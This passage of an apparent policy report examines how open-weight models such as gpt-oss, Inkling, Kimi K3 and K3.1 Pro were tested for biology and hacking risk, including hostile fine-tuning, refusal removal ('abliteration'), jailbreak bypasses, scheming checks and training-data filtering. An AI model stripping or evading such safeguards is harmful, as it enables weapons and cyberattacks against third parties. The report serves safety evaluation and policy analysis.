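On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model's gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error, and it scored 3 percentage points below o3. In five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack unaided. The researchers also tried having gpt-oss imitate a stronger model's successful attempts and letting it choose among several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than 4 percentage points.

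Removing refusals and adding a browser had both helped in biology, but they did little on the hacking tasks. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The model did not use the browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing advanced the task in only 4%. It failed mostly by mismanaging its time, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach.

Repeated attempts could partly make up for this. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 tries at each. An attacker could fail that many times while privately searching a copy of open-source code, but would probably trigger an alarm long before that inside a company's live network.

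#### The decision to publish

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach the High level in biology or cyber. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking to see whether the release would add to what people could do with existing open models. On most biology tests, at least one of the three already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. Both findings contributed to the decision to publish.

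The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model in biology. But OpenAI had not fine-tuned the other models or given them the same browser, so the comparison probably exaggerated its lead, which makes the conclusion about added risk more cautious than it first appears. OpenAI also did not measure in this study how dangerous Kimi K2 could become with the same fine-tuning and browser.

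OpenAI at first compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found that gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the review, and OpenAI's follow-up tests showed that both were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. If the review had ended on the original launch date, it might have reached a less reassuring conclusion about the same model. Özcan and colleagues criticise the decision for relying on a changing baseline and on OpenAI's internal rules, without outside oversight.

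OpenAI sought outside criticism of its fine-tuning method from METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. It first tried the fine-tuning on o4-mini, an existing closed model, so that the reviewers could comment before the final runs on gpt-oss. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. For example, it added training data on faulty protocols and a new troubleshooting test whose answers were not already online.

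OpenAI asked METR only for recommendations that OpenAI could carry out in 14 working days with data it could obtain. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, submitted its account to OpenAI for approval and did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. It also asked for OpenAI's criteria for deciding that a model has reached the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not reveal them. Outsiders can therefore see how gpt-oss scored but cannot check how close it came to the level at which OpenAI would have withheld it.

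### The tests of Inkling

Thinking Machines credits OpenAI with the framework for this kind of fine-tuning test and used a version of it on Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes Thinking Machines' internal tests in three areas. The first tested what the models knew about hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered other harmful requests, including some that involved using software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and sound.

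Four organisations received early access to the model. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable people, such as users who mentioned suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might scheme, sabotage work or recognise that it was being tested.

Thinking Machines also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. The modified versions gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models offered. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

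This review covered a wider range of harms than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or how easily it can be customised, could make a harmful ability easier to use, while OpenAI acknowledges that its study treated test scores as the only factor. But Thinking Machines' results are much harder to check, because its account gives no scores and does not name the open-weight models used for comparison. Readers cannot tell whether "comparable" means a difference of one point or ten.

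Thinking Machines also describes narrower fine-tuning than OpenAI's. It trained Inkling to comply, as in the first half of OpenAI's procedure, but does not report training the model to become better at biology or hacking. This omission may not matter much for biology, because much of the improvement in OpenAI's biology tests came from removing refusals and adding a browser. It leaves more doubt about what an attacker with good specialist data could achieve.

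### How common such tests are

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) observe that developers mostly use evaluation practices designed for closed models, and that these practices overlook risks specific to open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches to cover those risks, then systematically review how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. A family is a group of related models, such as Inkling and Inkling-Small.

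Only one of the 37 families met all four of the review's criteria, PE1 to PE4, and most met none. The poor result therefore isn't mainly due to families that missed just one criterion.

Casper and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about worst-case testing. Most technical reports for leading open-weight models contained no tests of tampering, and gpt-oss was the only such model for which they knew of published results from hostile fine-tuning before release. Casper also co-wrote the RAND review, so the two findings are not fully independent. A developer may also test privately and publish nothing. Those tests could still inform its own release decision, but a host, a government or a rival could not learn from them.

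Opinion among developers may be shifting. Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which says developers should treat worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning as necessary before publishing weights. It adds that auditors need full access to the weights and the model's internal workings, because they cannot imitate tampering through a chat window. It also proposes a lower threshold for counting an ability as dangerous in open models than in closed ones, since the developer has fewer ways to contain misuse after release.

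### Kimi K3's eleven days

Governments tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out, which is rare for open-weight models. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its hacking ability on 23 July 2026, a week after the hosted launch and four days before the deadline for releasing the weights. The 11 days between the launch and the release of the weights included seven working days, counting launch day, which is half the time OpenAI had allowed itself to carry out any one of METR's recommendations.

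The agencies used two tests. One was ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks use recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June. CAISI's separate assessment had given GLM-5.2 21.4%. K3 did not achieve the test's most serious result, running any code the attacker likes on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models achieved it in an average of 20.

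The other was the UK institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the strongest closed models step 28.5. The gap between steps 17 and 28.5 is larger than it looks because, as TechInformed explains, later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge.

K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the best closed models did so in six or seven. One success in ten is an imprecise measurement: the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. An attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

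1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%.

That calculation applies to a network like the simulated one, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way into the network.

#### What the testers could not do

Because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, the agencies could run only some of their usual tests. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than their estimates for other models. The published assessment does not cover biology or include results for a fine-tuned K3.

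The lack of fine-tuning probably matters less for hacking than it would for biology. K3 attempted attacks despite its safeguards, so removing them would have changed little. Further training in hacking might still have improved its performance. Such training did little for gpt-oss, but K3 has more than 20 times as many parameters, so that result may not apply to it. In biology, a test of the hosted K3 could have been a poor guide to what a fine-tuned version could do. Fine-tuning took gpt-oss from refusing all of OpenAI's long-form biology questions to outscoring experts on them, although it still scored below experts on laboratory troubleshooting.

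OpenAI and Thinking Machines published gpt-oss and Inkling partly because existing open models were about as capable in the areas they tested. K3 had a weaker case on this measure because it was clearly better at hacking than the best open model of the previous month. A reviewer with the assessment would have had to weigh that increase, but could still have approved the release because K3 remained well behind the closed models and could not produce the most serious kind of browser attack.

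Nothing suggests that anyone based such a decision on the assessment, and Moonshot kept to the date it had announced at the launch. To delay the release, the agencies would have had to find something alarming within a week and then persuade Moonshot to break a public promise.

### Tests that came after release

Outside testers had even less time with GLM-5.2, because Z.ai published the weights three days after the hosted launch. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a later test by SaferAI, a non-profit. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks, and it refused none of the tasks SaferAI set. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

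This comparison is more informative about the hosted versions than about the weights. An attacker using GLM-5.2 did not have to remove refusals, but if Z.ai had trained the model to refuse as often as Opus 4.7, someone could have removed them from a downloaded copy with little effort. The refusals would still have stopped people without the skill or interest to remove them, and would have protected users of hosts that run the original model.

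UK AISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with closed models followed in July, also after the weights were public. Tests done after a release can still be useful. UK AISI and CAISI had a baseline for K3 because they could run GLM-5.2 on the same tasks, and a company deciding whether to adopt GLM-5.2 could use SaferAI's results.

Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, shows that a model can have many independent scores without much evidence about its dangers. Epoch AI's index ranked it the best open model in its comparison, but the index measures general ability. Zhang notes that K2.5 set records at release for searching and browsing the web. Browsing was one of the two things that most improved gpt-oss's biology results, so a worst-case biology test would have been particularly informative for K2.5.

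### Whether speed causes thin review

If haste were the main reason for limited testing, developers that release less often should test more. The table compares each developer's average time between releases, based on the earlier list, with what is known about its testing before the weights were published.

| Developer | Average time between models | Tests before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 65 days | No published safety framework for GLM-5.2; vetted security partners tried GLM-5.3 first |
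| Moonshot | 80 days | Government cyber tests of the hosted K3 |
| DeepSeek | 132 days | Nothing comparable to OpenAI's study for the model that followed gpt-oss |
| OpenAI | One large release | Worst-case tests in biology and cyber, with outside review |
| Thinking Machines | One large release | Broad tests, four outside groups, versions trained to comply |

The two companies with a single large release tested most thoroughly, which is consistent with release pace affecting testing. The pattern does not hold among the other three, where DeepSeek took twice as long between models as Z.ai but did not publish more safety evidence. Five companies are too few to separate the effect of pace from differences in country, money and experience.

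Z.ai offers a better comparison because its release pace hardly changed between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.ai co-wrote that account, which does not include the evaluators' results. Still, by this account, Z.ai added a stage of review without slowing its releases. It may have done so because GLM-5.3 was far better at hacking than GLM-5.2.

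OpenAI and Anthropic now release closed models far more often than they used to, but both have kept testing for dangerous abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that, after extensive evaluations, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately funded state programme to develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that existing methods might soon be unable to give a clear answer, a problem that more time would not automatically solve. But published results rarely state how many days the testers had, so a closed developer could have shortened its tests without outsiders noticing. It would also be taking a smaller risk than an open-weight developer, because it can change or withdraw a hosted model later.

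The evidence that deadlines limit the depth of a review is more direct. OpenAI had no regular schedule of open-weight releases to keep, but its limit of 14 working days ruled out any recommendation that would take longer. NTIA quotes an estimate that substantial research on a model's social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. No outside group could do such work in the 3 days before GLM-5.2's weights came out, or the 11 days before K3's. Rivals' releases also add work, since each strong new model can make the comparison out of date.

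#### Cost and skill

The cost of computing is unlikely to stop the leading companies from running such a test. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget. A $1 million test would have cost about 1% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, and less than 0.1% of what Moonshot raised in two funding rounds. Testing a model as large as K3 could cost several times more, which a university or small company could not easily afford.

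Worst-case testing also requires scarce expertise. To build TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had scientists with doctorates write down protocols from their own laboratory work and had 12 others take the test to provide a human baseline. OpenAI also used private biology data and software it had developed for its closed models. A company that has only built general assistants would have to get most of this expertise, data and software from outside. Casper and colleagues add that tampering tests have no standard procedure and that the available tools cover only some of the ways to modify a model. Two developers who both claim to have done worst-case testing may therefore have run very different tests.

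#### Lack of obligation

Developers pay for safety tests that mostly protect other people, so they have a reason to do little testing unless someone requires more. Tech Policy Press reported that the US government's voluntary review programme for new models apparently excludes open-weight ones, partly because of a campaign led by NVIDIA and an association of smaller technology firms. Graham Webster of Stanford University, cited by The Next Web, says China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology.

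This explains some things that the pace of releases cannot, such as why a developer with four months between models would still publish no worst-case tests. It doesn't explain why OpenAI and Thinking Machines ran such tests, since their reviews were largely voluntary. Both companies say that an irreversible release calls for more care, and both probably also had reputations to protect.

#### Testing on a fast schedule

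Much of the work can begin before the new model exists. OpenAI rehearsed on o4-mini, which let it choose the data and training method and resolve many of the reviewers' objections while gpt-oss was still unfinished. Moonshot could do the same in the roughly 80 days between its releases by fine-tuning the current model to be as harmful as possible, correcting faults in the test, and running it again on the next model's near-final version. Testers can reuse training examples and test scripts from one model to the next, as attackers already do.

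*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly proposes that developers repeat only the tests affected by a material change, for example in the training data, the post-training methods or the model's use of tools. Most of the updates in the earlier list of releases would require at least some new tests under this rule, since developers usually publish them because of better post-training. An outside group could keep to this schedule only if the developer gave it the weights, or permission to fine-tune them, before public release.

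## Whether dangerous abilities can be kept out of the weights

Anyone with the weights can train away a model's refusals, so a model that never learned the dangerous material would be safer. Researchers have had some success in biology by removing the relevant texts from the training data. Keeping out hacking ability has proved harder. Moonshot cut hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the released model still solved 81% of the tasks in the company's own hacking test.

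### Filtering biology out of a model

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on the full training data and others on data from which they had removed documents that might teach facts relevant to biological weapons.

The filter had up to two stages. In the first, another language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological weapons. A simple program then searched the training data for these terms and kept every document that contained fewer than two of them, which was 91.58% of the pre-training documents. In the second stage, a small model trained to classify text identified which of the remaining documents were actually about the dangerous subjects, since a hospital's hygiene guide, for example, might mention pathogens repeatedly and still be harmless.

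The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed everything the word search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the pre-training documents, many of them harmless. The team found no loss of ability outside biology on standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. Filtering took only about a day and a half on 80 data-centre chips, and the second stage used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

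The team tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but closely related to dangerous ones. Always picking the longest answer was correct 46% of the time on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version, in which they rated each answer without seeing the alternatives.

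#### How long the filter held

The team then took the attacker's side and fine-tuned the models on the same 24,453 documents that had supplied the word list. Each training step used 16 passages of 2,048 tokens, or 32,768 tokens. Going through the documents twice came to 305 million tokens, so the attack took

305,000,000 ÷ 32,768 ≈ 9,300 steps,

which the paper rounds to 10,000. The filtered models resisted throughout.

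Methods that developers apply after pre-training have failed much sooner than filtering. One of the strongest, circuit breaking, trains added weights that scramble the model's internal signals on dangerous subjects but not on harmless ones. Latent adversarial training goes further by disturbing those signals during training to draw out the unwanted behaviour, so that the model learns to withstand such disturbances. Before any tampering, these methods worked about as well as filtering. But O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo existing methods of this kind within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often fewer, which means filtering lasted more than ten times as long. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly weakened circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models any dangerous knowledge.

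This is probably because post-training mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge. The knowledge stays in the weights, so an attacker only has to restore access to it. Filtering leaves much less knowledge to restore, so the attacker has to teach the model the subject.

Running the attack may not be very hard. It took 17 hours on two chips, and anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the main obstacle. The documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to put together. But nobody has established how good an attacker's data would need to be, and if ordinary published papers were enough, the data would be much easier to get.

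#### What the filter did not prevent

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with a summary of a relevant paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. Circuit breaking reduced their ability to use it, so it complements filtering, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

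O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is less reassuring when the model can search on its own and combine passages from many papers. For example, gpt-oss did better at biology when it could browse.

Filtering also works poorly against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. A model can learn these from almost any part of its training data, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small share of the documents. The team tried adding documents with deliberate errors about biological threats, hoping to confuse the model. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores.

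### Stronger filters and a problem of measurement

Removing whole documents wastes useful text, because a long article on cell biology may contain only two dangerous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to produce models that knew biology but not medicine. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and small models can learn it well enough to be tested on it. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens reduced the models' knowledge of biology less than removing documents did.

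Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models could also be trained to refuse medical questions at least as well as unfiltered ones, which eases the concern that removing a subject from the training data makes it harder to train a model to refuse questions about it.

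In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data. After every 50 normal training steps, they also took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical articles an attacker needed before the model predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered one. The models had about 1 billion parameters.

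| Safeguard | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 100,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after pre-training | 150,000 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pre-training | 2,090,000 |

Suppression made the attacker's work take about 20 times longer than filtering alone did, but only three times longer in the smallest model. It reduced general ability only slightly, though the model did somewhat worse at biology. The absolute numbers are still small, since 2.09 million tokens is roughly 0.01% of the 20 billion or so that a model of this size was trained on.

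By this measure, document filtering failed after 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 305 million. The studies used different subjects and models, but the difference in measure probably explains much of the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their style and vocabulary, long before it can answer difficult questions about them. Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model accordingly still did worse on medical questions after it had caught up at predicting the articles. A developer that reports how many tokens its filter withstands therefore also needs to state what the attacker was trying to recover.

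Some developers of specialised biology models already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's excludes a large set of viral proteins. Results for general models are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that the filtering OpenAI used for gpt-oss was ineffective. They add that such cases are hard to compare because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed.

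### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot applied the idea to hacking in K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models. When it launched the model on 23 October 2026, the company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot tried to keep dangerous abilities out of its model. The company had noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. It traced this to security tasks in reinforcement learning and security-related text in the data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training that uses more carefully chosen material. Moonshot removed the security tasks and text but kept the general coding tasks.

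It then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to turn the flaw into an attack that could run any code on the target. It had three attempts at each task. Constantin gives the scores for four models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
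|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over K3. The cuts took back 9.5 of them, about a sixth.

Allowing three attempts hides part of the effect. Suppose each attempt has the same independent chance p of success. The share of tasks solved is then

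1 − (1 − p)³.

A score of 90.5% corresponds to a 54% chance of success per attempt, and 81% to a 43% chance. An attacker would need five attempts with the released model to do at least as well as with three on the unfiltered one. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less on the hardest ones than this calculation suggests. Still, if an attacker can retry in private, the reductions add some time and computing but block few attacks.

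Filtering made more difference to K3.1 Pro's rank among open models. On Moonshot's test, an unfiltered version would have scored 4.8 points above V4.1 Flash, which already had the highest score of any open model, while the released version scored below it. By this measure the release added no risk, although a model that solves four out of five tasks is still dangerous.

The 81% figure is useful mainly for comparing models on the same test. K3 scored 33.3% on it, but in the joint British and American assessment published by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, K3 never reached the equivalent result in 41 tasks. The comparison also covers only the model as Moonshot released it, so it doesn't measure how quickly someone could restore the missing 9.5 points by fine-tuning K3.1 Pro on the kind of data that Moonshot removed.

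#### Moonshot's limit

Moonshot argued that the release was acceptable because K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also said that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review.

This limit moves like the baselines used to judge marginal risk. A developer following the rule may release an open-weight model with any ability that closed models had three months earlier, however dangerous. The rule also treats a closed model's abilities as if they were already available to everyone, although closed developers can refuse requests and monitor and ban customers. Its advantage is that it gives defenders some time with each new level of ability before open-weight models reach it.

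#### The twelve days and the outside tests

Maier notes that outsiders could not check Moonshot's figures during the 12 days between K3.1 Pro's hosted launch and the deadline for releasing its weights. They could test the hosted model but not the version made without the filter, so only Moonshot could say how much difference the filter had made.

The main outside results came after the weights were public. On 9 November, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of FAR.AI, 2026) reported that the model refused almost all direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but that its refusals were easy to bypass.

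On 8 December, 34 days after the deadline, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported tests on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June, and was the first open-weight model to reach that level. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, but neither model finished the hardest network.

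One of the networks, called Doing Life, imitates a small company that follows basic security advice and runs antivirus software on every machine. K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A difference of one attempt is far too small to rank the models, because the true success rate could plausibly be 7% to 65% for K3.1 Pro and 3% to 56% for Mythos 5.

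*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts the cost of a successful run at about $42. If failed runs cost as much and three in ten runs succeed, an attacker would pay $140 on average for each success. This figure excludes the cost of getting into a real network.

These results are compatible with Moonshot's stated aim. Mythos 5 was nearly five months old when K3.1 Pro's weights came out, and Anthropic had stronger models by then. AISI concluded that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap between open and closed models had broadly held. But AISI had switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test, while it used K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it. Anyone can now download a model with an ability that Anthropic's ordinary customers could use only with safeguards in place.

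The institute tested K3.1 Pro through its programming interface, without needing the weights, so it could in principle have run the same test during the 12 days. Moonshot would then have learned that even the filtered model matched the best closed hacking model of June.

### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Dangerous biology depends heavily on particular facts, such as which changes make a virus spread more easily. These facts appear in a small, recognisable part of the scientific literature, and a model that has not read about an experiment can't easily deduce its result. Hacking depends more on the general skill of reading code closely, noticing what the programmer overlooked and trying ways to exploit it. Programmers use much the same skill to fix faults, so almost any training that makes a model better at programming also makes it better at hacking.

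Moonshot's results fit this explanation. After the company removed the two sources it had identified, the model was still far better at hacking than K3, most likely because Moonshot kept the general coding practice. Similarly, the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 emerged during post-training.

Lost hacking ability may also be easier to restore than lost biology skills. The result of an attack on a program is visible at once, so a model can learn by trial and error without any dangerous texts. In biology, the equivalent feedback comes from laboratory experiments, which are slow and need equipment. Trial and error doesn't always work for hacking, though, and it hardly improved gpt-oss.

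Filtering hacking material out of training data would also hurt defenders more than filtering out material on dangerous viruses. A company may want a model that finds flaws in its own software, but it can do without one that knows how to make a virus more contagious. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

K3.1 Pro doesn't settle that question, because Moonshot filtered only part of the training. It built the model on K3's base, so the filtering could not remove what the base had learned in its original pre-training. Moonshot also removed only material about security and left in the wider range of low-level programming, from which a model might learn the same skills. A model filtered from the start could be much weaker at hacking, though it would probably lose more coding ability too.

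The evidence for biology has gaps too. O'Brien and colleagues tested models with 6.9 billion parameters that were not trained as assistants, and K3 is about 400 times as large. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, but larger models may also learn more from the few dangerous documents a filter misses. Casper and colleagues list other difficulties, including texts in many languages and narrow scientific topics, where filtering has worked less well than for whole fields.

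### What filtering costs a developer

Filtering training data takes a manageable amount of computing. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data for a training run of 550 billion tokens. Moonshot trained K2.6 on roughly 15 trillion more tokens than K2, and that addition is about 27 times the size of O'Brien's run. If the work grew in proportion, filtering the added tokens would take 41 days on the 80 chips O'Brien's team used, or about four days on 800. A developer can filter while preparing the data, so it need not delay the release.

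A developer may not discover that a filter misses too much until testing the finished model. Correcting the mistake could then mean training a new base model, which takes weeks or months. The developer can reduce this risk by trying the filter on small models first, but a small model may fail to learn a dangerous skill that a large one would pick up from the same data.

New base models come out many months apart, and the updates in between inherit whatever the base has learned. If worst-case testing of an update reveals dangerous biological knowledge, the developer can quickly add refusals, but these are easy to remove. It can also filter the data for later training stages, as Moonshot did. But it may have to wait for the next base model to permanently remove knowledge learned in the original pre-training. Releasing updates more often therefore gives a developer more chances to find such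 a problem, but not to fix it in the base model.

Filtering may also make a model less useful to biologists, doctors and security teams. More precise filters reduce this loss. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a model could connect trusted users to a database of the missing facts. This wouldn't restrict people who download the weights, because they could connect their own database.

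Filtering doesn't seem to have reduced K3.1 Pro's general performance much. Moonshot AI reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. The filtered model is therefore still competitive, but the exact loss is unknown without a coding score for the unfiltered version.

The harder problem in a race is that a developer accepts these drawbacks alone, while the protection depends on its rivals. Attackers can choose the most useful open model, and V4.1 Flash was already slightly better at hacking than the filtered K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test. Because the lead changes so often, filtering delays public access to the ability by only a few weeks if the next leader does not filter too. That delay can still be worthwhile when filtering takes so little computing, especially if defenders use the time to repair software. In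 biology, preparing a defence can take years, so filtering would help much less unless most developers of leading open models did it.

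## Misuse of modified models after release

People have removed the refusals from thousands of open-weight models, and in tests such models comply with most harmful requests. There is much less evidence that people have used them to do harm. The strongest evidence concerns sexual abuse imagery, which offenders often make with modified image generators. British officials linked open models to a rise in cyberattacks in autumn 2026, but did not name the models or report whether anyone had modified them.

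### How many stripped models exist

In late 2025, Casper found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated". Abliteration means editing a model's weights, without further training, to suppress the internal signal behind refusals. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched for a wider set of labels and found 8,608 repositories, the pages where people download models. The labels included "roleplay", so some of those models may still have had all their safeguards.

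10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives a more detailed breakdown for January 2024 to early March 2026. The company used a language model to classify 17,727 search results and discarded the irrelevant ones, leaving 12,360 repositories. Of these, 3,471 held original stripped models, and most of the others held compressed copies. Nobody checked the classifications by hand, so the numbers are approximate. The American public radio station WYSU (2026) counted only abliterated models and reported a rise from about 600 in 2024 to more than 6,000 in May 2026.

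| Source | Date of count | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Results of a broad label search | 8,608 |
| Casper | Late 2025 | Results for two labels | About 7,000 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Original stripped models only | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals, copies, merged models and harmful data sets | 12,360 |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |

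These totals measure different things, so together they don't show a trend. In 10a Labs' data, only 28% of the repositories held originals. If the same share applied to Casper's 7,000, about 2,000 would be original stripped models and the rest copies.

The compressed copies still matter because they run on cheaper machines and stay online if the original disappears. Three accounts made 52% of them. One of those accounts and the 936 copies it published are no longer on Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models remain elsewhere.

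#### Downloads and base models

The models in Sokhansanj's collection had 43.1 million downloads by September 2025. That is a small part of the traffic on Hugging Face, where one popular small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Downloads are also a poor way to count users. A rented server may download the same model every time it starts, while someone who gets the file from a friend isn't counted.

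Downloads are even more concentrated than copies, with five accounts supplying 61% of them. *what does abliteration actually cost* reports about 216,000 downloads for a single stripped version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B.

Most stripped models come from Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. 10a Labs traced 57% of the repositories to Western base models and 38% to Chinese ones. Llama accounted for 52% of the Western group and Qwen for 80% of the Chinese group, so each supplied roughly 30% of the total:

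0.57 × 0.52 ≈ 0.30 and 0.38 × 0.80 ≈ 0.30.

People who remove safeguards from models tend to choose small ones. About 41% of the repositories hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which can run on a laptop. The total number of modified models is therefore a poor guide to how many modified copies exist of a very large model such as Kimi K3.

### What the models do in tests

Sokhansanj gave 50 harmful requests to 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Size made little difference, as some models with 14 billion parameters complied at least as often as others with 70 billion. The requests ranged from criminal instructions to breaches of European or Chinese AI rules, so compliant answers were not always dangerous.

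Tech Against Terrorism, which works to keep terrorists from exploiting technology, ran a narrower pilot test in 2026. It tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 responses, about 90 per model. Each request came in three versions, one that stated a harmful purpose, one that gave no purpose, and one that claimed to come from a researcher. The testers asked once and did not follow up.

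Two of the models were stripped versions that outsiders had published, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals, and another 15% warned about the danger but still answered. About a third of the responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would return.

Stripping adds more when the original model refuses more reliably. In the pilot, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, so stripping could raise compliance from roughly 20% to nearly 100%. They already complied with about two thirds of requests about topics such as avoiding detection, which leaves much less to gain. Merely claiming to be a researcher raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Many people could therefore get a harmful answer from an unmodified model, though with a stripped one they wouldn't need to find the right wording.

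Neither test measures whether someone could carry out a crime with the answers. Stripping can also make a model less accurate, and a model that answers every question badly may help an attacker less than one that sometimes refuses. Tech Against Terrorism recommends separate measures of how often a model complies and how useful its answers are.

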